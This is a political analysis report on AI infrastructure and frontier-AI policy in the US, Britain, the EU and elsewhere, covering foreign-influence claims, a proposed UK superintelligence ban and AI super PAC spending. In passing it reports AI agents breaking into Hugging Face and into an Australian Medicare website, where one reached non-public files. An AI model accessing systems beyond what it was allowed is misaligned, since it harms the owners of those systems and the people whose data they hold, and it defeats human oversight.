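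Some accusations have turned out to lack evidence. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in Stratos, a huge data centre planned in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that two local organisations were working for China. KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, took in about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in other years. O'Leary later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation lawsuit. He had also described a resistance fund of hundreds of millions of dollars. His team could point to only tens of thousands that might have come from abroad, according to The Insider, a Russian news site summarising *The Washington Post*.

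The congressional inquiry is unfinished. In July Smith's committee subpoenaed the financial records of three organisations that Singham has funded, and it might question 21 of their officials and staff under oath (Zhang, 2026, *House Panel Warns Singham-Linked Nonprofits Of Possible Depositions Over Subpoenas*). One of the three, BreakThrough News, says that it takes no outside editorial direction and that the committee is targeting its journalists for their opinions. Another, The People's Forum, called the demand a "witch hunt", and lawyers for the groups noted that Singham is an American citizen (Vlădescu, 2026, *ONG asociate miliardarului marxist Singham sfidează Congresul*). Refusing to hand over records does not prove guilt, but the records could still change what is known about the groups.

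People who study foreign influence mostly doubt that China has had much effect. Darren Linvill, who tracks such campaigns at Clemson University, said his team had not found much, and that Chinese state media cares more about what Americans think of China than about what they think of their neighbours. Masley (2026), who has little sympathy for the protesters' politics, reached the same conclusion in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*. He accepts that groups aligned with China have helped to block data centres in one or two places, alongside many angry locals. He also cites Heatmap polls in which voters were evenly split on a nearby data centre in August 2025 but opposed one by 71% to 21% the following May, a change too large to be plausibly explained by a few bots with little or no audience.

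Sam Lyman, the institute's head of research, told a House subcommittee that a foreign campaign exists but that Americans also have genuine concerns, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout*. Senator Tom Cotton's office published a letter that asks the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence but also calls worries about energy costs and natural resources valid. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum went further, saying that the opposition was "not organic and local".

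The evidence supports Lyman's cautious version much better than Burgum's. China has tried to exploit the dispute, and some of the groups involved follow Beijing's line, but nobody has shown that China created the opposition or made it much larger. Ryan Fedasiuk of the conservative American Enterprise Institute takes Chinese propaganda seriously, but he said that telling opponents of data centres that the Communist Party had paid for their views was a losing message. Farmers who have spent the summer at zoning meetings will know that the claim is false.

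### Britain and Europe, which depend on American companies

Outside the United States and China, the usual worry is dependence on foreign AI. In Britain, people mostly use this worry to argue for building data centres. Andy Burnham's Labour government wants 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, about three times the current capacity of all the country's data centres. John Healey, the chancellor, told a parliamentary committee in November that the target was linked to national sovereignty and that Britain needed the capacity to protect its independence. He did not want AI applications abroad to use British health or security data, according to Lebanon 24, which summarised a Bloomberg report.

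Ministers also use national language to reassure people who distrust the industry. TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised that the expansion of data centres would not purely serve "foreign firms and foreign billionaires". The government then published a Data Centre Covenant on 28 October. The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) lists the covenant's five tests, which cover energy costs, investment in local communities, environmental standards, jobs and British suppliers, and security. Data centres that the government considers strategic must pass all five to get extra help, such as a faster grid connection.

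None of the five tests is about who owns the data centre. This matters because a data centre in Essex that used American chips to run an American company's models would keep patients' data in Britain but leave the country dependent on decisions made in California and Washington. *The Economist*, in an article reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *Britain is struggling to build data centres*, suggests that a country is sovereign if it has enough leverage to stop others holding it to ransom. Britain could get that leverage from its research and service industries while renting computing power in several countries with cheap electricity, such as Finland. James Wise, who chairs the government's Sovereign AI unit, agrees that a country can have more AI companies without more data centres, though he worries about losing growth and tax revenue to other countries.

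The Labour left uses the same dependence to argue for stricter rules. Hansen fears that American technology companies have captured British policy, and questions whether letting them build large data centres across the country protects the national interest. In September the congress of the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, unanimously passed a motion to protect public datasets, such as health records, from the influence of American technology firms. The motion also called for an independent AI regulator with powers to audit companies' code and fine them. Hansen wants Burnham to return to Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Such regulation would apply to frontier developers from any country, including Britain.

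Burnham prefers to appeal to national pride in British leadership. In his speech to the Labour conference, he recalled that Britain had led the first industrial revolution and asked why it could not lead the next. He promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to work on a global code for AI. However, Hansen points out that the G20 decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block the code.

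The European Commission also plans to triple the EU's data centre capacity within about seven years to close the gap with the United States and China, according to E&E News' *The EU wants to build thousands more data centers* (2026). Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create zones in every member state where developers could avoid some environmental assessments, land permits and public consultations. SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, argues in *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* that American technology companies and investors would benefit most.

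If SOMO is right, Europeans would give up some say over what companies build near them and get little independence in return. The Commission could reduce that risk by favouring European companies, but that also has critics. On the page that carries its *Data Centres* (2026), the British trade association techUK complains that the EU's plans may confuse a company's nationality with its trustworthiness. A European company can certainly mishandle data, but the main fear in Brussels is that a foreign government could order its companies to cut Europe off, and even a trustworthy American company would have to obey American law.

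### Sovereign AI and digital colonialism

Canada and India use the phrase "sovereign AI" to mean having more AI of their own, and neither country's programme is an argument against frontier AI. In December 2024 the Canadian government launched a Sovereign AI Compute Strategy worth C$2 billion, which pays for public supercomputers and helps companies build data centres in Canada. One of the first companies to benefit, the Canadian developer Cohere, turned to an American company, CoreWeave, to run the data centre. India's government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 and later chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a language model for the country. India is also seeking more high-end chips and closer partnerships with the United States, IANS reports. Neither country can yet do without American technology, so both are trying to choose more carefully how they depend on it.

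Critics who speak of digital colonialism are much more hostile to the companies. Michael Kwet, a scholar of technology and empire, argued in 2019 that American corporations control the software, hardware and networks on which poorer countries rely. He compared this infrastructure to the railways that colonial powers built to carry away raw materials. Applied to AI, the argument is that poorer countries supply data, minerals and cheap labour while the profits and decisions stay in the United States.

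In May 2024, 97 workers in Kenya who had labelled data or moderated content for American technology companies wrote to Joe Biden and compared their working conditions to modern slavery. They wanted fair pay and the right to organise, and did not ask the companies to stop developing AI. The African Union's AI strategy, adopted the same year, calls for African data, skills and computing power.

In Latin America the complaint has led both to resistance and to home-grown models. Residents of Santiago, Chile, fought a Google data centre for years because they feared for their water supply. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court ordered a reassessment of the project's effect on the local aquifer, and Google dropped the original design. Chile's national AI centre coordinates Latam-GPT, a language model trained on material from across the region. Someone can consistently oppose the data centre and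 support the model, because the objection is to giving up water for a foreign company's profit, and a regional model would at least serve local people.

Criticising AI as "digital colonialism" doesn't reliably indicate what someone thinks of superintelligence. Better terms could satisfy a critic who objects that Kenyan workers earn too little or that Chile gets too little in return for its water, but not PauseAI, which objects to frontier development regardless of who profits. These critics and PauseAI could still cooperate on limits to corporate power, much as Sanders and Bannon do.

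Polls suggest that few people in some poorer countries want to stop data centre construction. The polling company Public First, which is separate from the American super PAC network of the same name, surveyed 15 large countries and found the most support for building more AI data centres in Nigeria, at 74%, and India, at 65%. Support was lowest in the United States, at 26%, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests*. People who expect a data centre to bring investment and better services may welcome one, and few of them have yet lived near a very large site.

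### Whether national arguments persuade voters

Britain offers the best evidence that a desire to avoid dependence on other countries can make AI infrastructure popular. In a 2026 poll by PF Global, Britons supported data centre development by 48% to 32%, while Americans opposed it by 46% to 32%. These figures come from an Armenian translation of a Politico article, published on mitk.am. A policy manager at PF Global said Britons saw the main benefit as not having to rely on other countries for AI infrastructure and data storage. This argument is less persuasive in the United States, which already has most of the leading companies and where electricity bills mattered more in the midterms.

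The explanation is plausible, but other polls give very different figures. In Public First's 15-country survey, about 30% of Britons wanted more AI data centres, only four points above the American figure. *Gen Z don't want data centres in their backyard* (Data Centre & Network News, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 69% of Britons supported new data centres across the country. Wording probably accounts for much of the difference, since YouGov asked about data centres in general and Public First asked about building more of them for AI. The 48% in the PF Global poll supported development as a way to keep a leading position in technology, so they may have chosen an answer that already contained a national argument.

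Britons also have less experience of data centres. techUK calculates that the United States has 22 times Britain's capacity, or five times as much per person, and two-thirds of Britons told PF Global that they knew very little about the subject. Support is lower for data centres nearby, falling from 69% nationally to 56% locally in the YouGov poll. When the research group More in Common asked in August about having various things near home, people rated an AI data centre below a gas power station and above only a nuclear plant. Clive Lewis, a Labour MP with a 150-megawatt project planned in his constituency, says he gets more letters about data centres than about almost anything else. British opinion could become more like American opinion if Britain builds as much as its government wants.

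Party loyalty may matter as much as nationality. According to Public First (2026), Democrats account for a large part of America's unusual hostility. Walker cites an August YouGov poll in which about 60% of Democrats called new data centres bad for the country, compared with 33% of Republicans. Among Republicans who identify with the MAGA movement, 45% called them good and fewer called them bad. These Republicans may have accepted Trump's argument about China or may simply trust him.

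In the November midterms, appealing to the race with China did not help Republicans where they needed it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes as saying that "beat China" had not resonated at all in the places that mattered. It also reports that other strategists said the party's message on AI had failed. An analysis by *The Economist*, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats*, is consistent with this. Before the election, around 17% of Trump's 2024 voters living within two kilometres of a data centre planned to vote for a Democrat, compared with 6% of his voters elsewhere.

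Voters may still care about the race with China. Most people in September's CBS News poll wanted America to be faster than China, but people can want that and still refuse to accept a higher electricity bill or a noisy data centre nearby, especially if they think the gains will probably go to a few billionaires. Joynes was also explaining a heavy defeat that had many other causes, so her remark is weak evidence about this message.

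An experiment suggests why patriotic appeals for data centres might struggle. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, randomly assigned people to consider a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. People judged the other facilities on their own merits, but their answers about data centres seemed to reflect their opinion of the whole AI industry. The experiment did not test messages about China or national independence, so it cannot show whether they would have helped. But if people were judging the industry, a politician who says that the nation needs a data centre must first convince voters that the companies behind it are on the nation's side.

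## Parties and parliaments in Britain, Europe and elsewhere

British law on frontier AI depends mostly on what the prime minister wants. The government controls the House of Commons timetable on most days, and bills from ordinary MPs normally get only 13 Fridays in a parliamentary session, so campaigners can win over dozens of MPs from several parties and still not get a vote.

### Labour's missing AI bill

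Labour won the 2024 election after promising in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for frontier developers. The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July but did not announce a bill. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed legislation to stay in step with the Trump administration. When asked for a timetable in January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan said the government "does not speculate on legislation" for future sessions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

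When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, Hansen treats that bill as a much weaker substitute for the manifesto promise, and he blames advisers to the former prime minister, Keir Starmer, for adopting the technology industry's free-market outlook. That may be part of the explanation, but Starmer's government also badly needed economic growth and hoped that American investment would provide some.

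Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, has given AI more attention, bringing the AI minister into the Cabinet, but has not revived the promised bill. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, another King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027 because the current session began only in May 2026. Burnham could still introduce a bill without waiting for the next speech.

### How ControlAI found a sponsor

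Leticia García Martínez, an adviser at ControlAI, wrote in 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians and that very few were up to date on AI. A small organisation can have a lot of influence because many legislators have never heard a detailed argument from anyone else.

Members of both Houses soon made similar arguments. In January 2026 a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. Like ControlAI, PauseAI helped parliamentarians. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare for it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

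Alex Sobel, a Labour MP from Leeds, became ControlAI's most useful ally. They first worked together on a cybersecurity bill amendment that would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. More than 10 MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Sobel announced that he would also propose a ban on superintelligence. He argued in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published by PoliticsHome, that a superintelligent system built with current methods would threaten the country that made it as much as any other.

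Sobel acknowledged that his bill might not produce an international agreement, but thought it would "compel the government to reckon" with the danger. MPs outside the government often introduce private members' bills for this purpose, because a minister has to respond even when the bill has no chance of passing.

### The ban and the government's refusal

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. ControlAI's draft had been online for months. The bill would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, which is defined by the danger it poses to national security. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and technical steps that could contribute to such a system, according to an article on Mondaq (2026).

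Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reported that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service. John McDonnell, from the Labour left, signed alongside Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use the G20 presidency to build a "coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

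The signatories were experienced and came from several parties, but they were far fewer than the at least 125 lawmakers in ControlAI's wider coalition, who had called for binding regulation, not a ban. Some who did not sign may have missed the letter, while others may have found a ban too drastic. In either case, ControlAI cannot count the whole coalition as supporters of Sobel's bill.

Ministers refused to support a ban on superintelligent AI, but said they were "exploring" more targeted action on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). They also rejected the proposed shutdown powers, which members of the House of Lords had taken up. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere.

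The Cabinet Office's objection is correct about models that run abroad, but it does not rule out a use for the amendment in Britain. If a dangerous system were running in a British data centre, a minister might want the power to shut the centre down even if copies of the system existed in Virginia. The power would be a limited emergency measure, and its supporters would be wrong to present it as a way of controlling superintelligence worldwide.

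Narayan opposed the ban for a stranger reason, saying at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had already "effectively banned" superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

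John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on copyrighted work without permission may have to pay the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. It could also buy licences or train the model abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law was never meant to stop anyone from deploying a dangerous system, and Sobel's bill would cover deployment as well as development. Narayan's point about energy and data centres also holds only for now, since his own government wants to triple the country's data centre capacity.

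### What happened on 13 November

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills for that day. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Bills introduced this way usually wait behind those of MPs who won priority in an annual ballot.

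MPs take these bills in order, and the Friday sitting normally ends in the early afternoon. A bill they do not reach by then can advance without debate only if nobody objects. A government whip, one of the MPs who manage their party's votes, can stop it with a one-word objection.

Even the first bill on the list, Liberal Democrat Andrew George's proposal to require planning permission for turning a house into a second home, failed to get through. George said ministers had blocked it, according to ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026). Sobel's bill had almost no chance of a proper debate, with 11 bills ahead of it and the government opposed, and there is no sign that it advanced. It was not among the 28 bills that UK Parliament listed for 4 December, the last such Friday before this account ends.

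This outcome is very weak evidence of how many MPs would vote for a ban. Britain has no equivalent of the discharge petition, which lets a majority of the US House of Representatives force a vote against the speaker's wishes. Sobel would need the government to give his bill time, or at least to stop objecting to it.

### A wider bill from the Joint Committee on Human Rights

In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, proposed broader AI legislation that might be easier for Labour to accept. It wanted a single independent regulator with a legal basis and the power to punish companies. Stricter duties would apply to riskier systems, and every company in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee also wanted to ban some uses, such as subliminal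 manipulation.

Its members were particularly concerned that nobody in Britain can require a test before a company releases a model, or stop the release if the result is alarming. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to Mondaq's legal commentary, Anthropic decided not to give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release. A statutory regulator could require access as a condition of selling a model in Britain, though a company might respond by not selling it there.

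Sobel chairs this committee too, so its report does not show that other politicians reached his conclusions independently. Other members still had to agree to it, and they proposed risk-based regulation of AI instead of simply copying his ban. Liam Byrne, the Labour chairman of another Commons committee, called the AI Security Institute to give evidence in October, which suggests that interest had spread beyond Sobel's allies.

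Trade unions also want a regulator, but they talk mostly about power in the workplace. At the TUC's September congress, its leader Paul Nowak demanded "more control over this technology" for workers. LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI* reports that Louise Haigh, in effect Burnham's deputy, told delegates that the government had a "solemn duty" to reduce the dangers. She promised to work with unions and said workers should share in productivity gains, but she did not promise a bill. The unions' ties to Labour give them access to ministers that PauseAI lacks, and they will probably use it first to bargain over jobs.

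### Where the British parties stand

Labour's position in December 2026 was that frontier AI is dangerous, but that Britain should deal with it through international talks and voluntary testing while building more data centres. Ministers differ in how worried they sound. In October, Narayan sought a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reported that Burnham warned two months later that AI could develop faster than humans can control it. Some Labour MPs want him to act on that warning. Darren Jones wrote an open letter calling for the United Nations to intervene in the unsafe development of superintelligence.

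The Conservatives have moved away from the approach of Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister hosted the first global AI safety summit and set up the testing institute. Their current leader, Kemi Badenoch, is more worried that strict rules and expensive electricity will drive companies away. "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it," she said in July (Koopman, 2026, *Kemi Badenoch*). But a month earlier, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes had pressed the government to consider an AI bill covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

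Reform UK, Nigel Farage's radical-right party, is the hardest to classify. It has promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet content, which suggests a dislike of technology regulators. Gawain Towler, its former head of press, writes in *The Question the Machine Asks* that he would prefer it if AI had arrived a century later, but that it will not slow down "to suit English comfort". He criticises Labour for relying on a venture capitalist's plan and the Conservatives for having no philosophy of AI. His essay is not party policy, but it is closer to reluctant acceptance than to Steve Bannon's demand for government approval of new models.

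The Liberal Democrats promised a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors in their 2024 manifesto. Some Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party (SNP) parliamentarians signed the September letter, but their signatures do not commit either party to a ban. The SNP has limited power over the issue because Scotland's devolved institutions can grant or refuse planning permission for data centres but cannot set Britain's policy on frontier models.

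The Greens are the most interested in who owns AI. Luck's *AI could be brought into public ownership, Green Party deputy leader suggests* reports that at the party's October conference, deputy leader Rachel Millward imagined technology that "serves communities" and belongs to the public instead of to "silicon valley proto-fascists". In the same speech, she firmly promised to nationalise two water companies before Christmas. She gave no such timetable for AI, and it is difficult to see how a British government could nationalise companies based in California.

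No large British party has adopted the ban. This makes it easier for politicians from different parties to support it together, but voters who want a ban cannot vote for a party that is likely to govern and would pass one.

### The European Parliament and the AI Act

In the European Union, the argument is about an existing law, the AI Act, which includes binding rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy almost kept those rules out in November 2023, when they proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, partly because France wanted to protect Mistral, a promising French developer. The European Parliament's negotiators, led by Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, insisted on legal duties. The Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

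The European Parliament's political groups disagreed more about particular uses of AI than about frontier models. In June 2023 the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) tried to let the police use live facial recognition in some cases, while the Socialists, Liberals, Greens and Left mostly defended a complete ban. The EPP lost that vote, but governments later won several exceptions for the police.

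In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on important parts of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps choose job applicants. More than 120 civil society groups and unions opposed the wider package of changes to digital law.

The Parliament nevertheless backed a delay in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The centre-right, Socialist, Liberal, Green and Left groups hold only about 500 of the 720 seats, so dozens of members further to the right must also have voted for it. The majority was also too large to have come from the right alone. Members had added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people, which probably made the package easier for the left to accept. Many also accepted the argument that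 companies could not follow the rules until the technical standards were ready.

The groups still wanted different things from the package. The EPP presented it as a way to reduce paperwork for European companies, and the conservative and radical-right groups generally wanted to go further. Greens and members of the Left were the most suspicious of loosening the rules, while the Socialists accepted a delay but tried to protect the substance of the Act. The EPP had some leverage over them because in November 2025 it had passed cuts to environmental reporting rules with votes from the radical right.

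The delay did not apply to the Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which had started in August 2025. Campaigners against superintelligence could therefore see the vote as a minor setback, but unions worried about automated hiring lost more than a year of protection. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 vote was about banning superintelligence.

### Two governing parties on the European right

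Sweden's centre-right Moderate Party has been among the clearest supporters of delaying the EU's AI rules. In June 2025 its leader, Ulf Kristersson, who was then prime minister, called the rules confusing and wanted to pause them. Arba Kokalari, also a Moderate, then became one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Commission's proposal. The Moderates worried that European companies would fall behind, much as Badenoch worries that British ones will.

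Brothers of Italy, the radical-right party of prime minister Giorgia Meloni, is more willing to legislate, but mostly about how people use AI. In September 2025 her coalition passed a national AI law in the Senate by 77 votes to 55, with the centre-left opposition voting against. It requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI and sets prison terms of one to five years for spreading harmful deepfakes. It also allows up to €1 billion of public investment in technology companies. The law explicitly adds no duties for frontier developers beyond those in the EU's AI Act.

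Meloni often says that AI must keep human beings at its centre, and in 2024 she invited Pope Francis to address the G7 leaders on the subject. American religious conservatives use similar language about AI. But Bannon uses it to attack his own party's alliance with technology companies, whereas Meloni is in government and wants Italy to have such companies. A radical-right party's dislike of global elites does not reliably predict whether it will restrain frontier AI.

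### Party conflict in Australia and South Korea

Australia's Labor government considered strict AI rules and then dropped them. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight. He lost his cabinet post after the 2025 election but kept arguing for an AI law as a backbencher. In December 2025 the government published a national plan that relied mainly on existing laws and a new safety institute. The Greens criticised the plan for conceding too much to technology companies.

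The argument changed after an OpenAI agent got into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. The government did not find out until September. According to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, the agent had reached both public and non-public files, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable". By November the government was planning tougher rules, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

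Australia's voting system gives the Greens more influence over those rules than the British Greens have. Australians elect their Senate by proportional representation, and Labor does not have a majority there. Labor can pass a bill in the Senate with Green votes alone, so the Greens can ask for stricter terms in return. Labor can also turn to the conservative opposition if it wants a weaker law. Campaigners therefore have more reason to lobby the Greens in Australia than in Britain.

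In South Korea, the main parties agreed about powerful AI but disagreed about its use in schools. In December 2024 the National Assembly passed a general AI law by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, even though the country was in a constitutional crisis. The Assembly impeached the acting president the next day. The law supports the industry and sets safety duties for developers of very large models. Both main parties had reasons to support the technology, because South Korea has its own AI developers and two of the world's most important makers of memory chips.

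In South Korea, AI textbooks met more public opposition than rules for very large models, because parents could see how the software affected their children's school day, while the rules affected almost nobody directly. The conservative government wanted schools to use tablets with software that adjusted lessons to each pupil. Many parents and teachers objected to more screen time, and a petition against the plan gathered more than 50,000 signatures. The Democratic Party, then in opposition, used its majority in the Assembly to pass a bill stripping the software of its status as an official textbook, but the acting president vetoed it. After winning the presidency in June 2025, the Democrats passed the change again.

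### How these systems differ from the American one

Party discipline is the greatest obstacle for campaigners in Britain. Labour won a majority of 174 seats in 2024, so nearly 90 of its MPs would have to vote with a united opposition to defeat the government. MPs who rebel risk their chances of becoming ministers, or even their membership of the parliamentary party. American legislators also face pressure from their leaders, but Senator Josh Hawley can build his career partly on opposing his party's AI policy because Republican leaders cannot remove him as the party's candidate.

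Party discipline would also help campaigners if they persuaded the prime minister. Labour could pass its promised bill without opposition votes, whereas a US president generally needs some senators from the other party. ControlAI's work with backbenchers may therefore matter most as a way to reach the people who set the government's priorities.

Money has less direct influence on British elections than on American ones. Parties could each spend about £34 million nationally on the 2024 general election, and outside groups face much lower limits. Political advertising on television is illegal. A British super PAC could not legally spend tens of millions of pounds to defeat one candidate. These rules protect critics of AI from the industry's money, but they also limit wealthy supporters of AI safety. Companies can still employ lobbyists and offer investment, which may matter more to ministers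 than campaign donations.

British residents also have fewer ways to force a decision. They can object to a data centre and vote out their councillors, but they cannot collect signatures for a binding ban as people did in Ohio. Ministers can overrule councils and have approved several data centres that councils in southern England refused. Residents may still get their objections to Parliament by writing to their MPs, but MPs hear about many other issues too.

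The AI companies are mostly beyond Britain's control, though the British state already uses their products. Dunn reports in *The silent coup* (2026) that an act of Parliament contains text from a language model. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) argues that Britain should not copy American resistance to AI, because its service economy needs American investment and Britain would lose influence if it shut the companies out. The article instead recommends sharing the profits more widely and protecting workers.

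That argument is reasonable when applied to broad limits on AI, which could be expensive for Britain and barely slow frontier development. It is weaker against a narrow ban on superintelligence. Banks and hospitals could keep using today's products, and the ban would apply to staff at Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. Such a British law could not stop a laboratory in California, but Burnham could point to it when asking other G20 governments to adopt policies of their own.

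## Campaign money and the 2026 US midterm elections

Leading the Future, the largest American AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 and copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions on the 2024 elections. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes the strategy as raising a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who support regulation, and giving money to friendly politicians in both parties.

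A group that spends heavily against legislators who sponsor AI laws doesn't have to defeat all of them. If one sponsor loses an expensive race, others may decide not to sponsor such laws. If hundreds of politicians think they could be the next target, the fund can influence them without spending most of its money.

The advertisements need not mention the industry. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump Conservative" and never referred to AI, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. But this tactic was harder to use for AI than for cryptocurrency. Semafor pointed out in November 2025 that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, so few voters cared who was paying for Fairshake's advertisements. Most Americans already had an opinion about AI, so an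 opponent could make an issue of the donors.

### Four groups and their donors

Leading the Future's largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them. These figures come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which collects filings with the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future is the lead committee and passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

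The Public First network has the same structure. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, runs its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. The network wants frontier companies to be more open about their work and opposes federal preemption of state laws. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Older reports give the figure as $20 million, which was correct at the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

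Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which Gage classes as AI Populists, mostly attack candidates instead of supporting them. Guardrails launched in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future, and wants to make the industry's money "politically toxic". Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, lead Tomorrow Together.

The table combines Gage's account with the networks' own results in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

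| Group | Main known donors | Party strategy | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Supported candidates in both parties and attacked one Democrat | 41 of 48 candidates elected to Congress, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Supported candidates in both parties who favour stricter rules | 10 of 17 candidates elected to Congress |
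| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees and two unions of teachers and academics | Attacked four Republicans and one Democrat | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Gage names no individual donors | Attacked six Republicans | All six targets lost |

### How much they really spent

The networks announced much larger sums than those in the FEC filings. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* (2026) finds $80.8 million in the filings. Part of the difference is another $25 million that Brockman had planned to give before he changed his mind. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

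Both groups also report more spending than outside sources count. Leading the Future puts its spending at $54 million or more, while Citation Needed counts $37.3 million in independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a federal candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Public First claims more than $63 million, while Transformer lists about $26 million, with $18.5 million for Public First's Democratic arm and, in *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), $7.9 million for its Republican arm.

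The networks may still be telling the truth, because independent expenditures leave out polling, issue advertisements and state races. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. But outsiders cannot check most of the remaining $37 million that Public First says it spent.

The two trackers also disagree about the total for the industry's side. Gage, using Transformer's data from 6 November, puts it at $27.9 million, about $9 million less than Citation Needed. The trackers nearly agree on Think Big, so the difference probably lies in American Mission's filings. Gage's total for all AI super PACs is $72.3 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a separate count of $79 million.

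Both networks have faced complaints about secrecy. In May the Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accused Think Big and American Mission of hiding what they bought by paying through shell companies. Public First's super PACs received about $24 million through its nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's donations on elections, but donations that fund the nonprofit's other work let it spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

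### The Alex Bores primary

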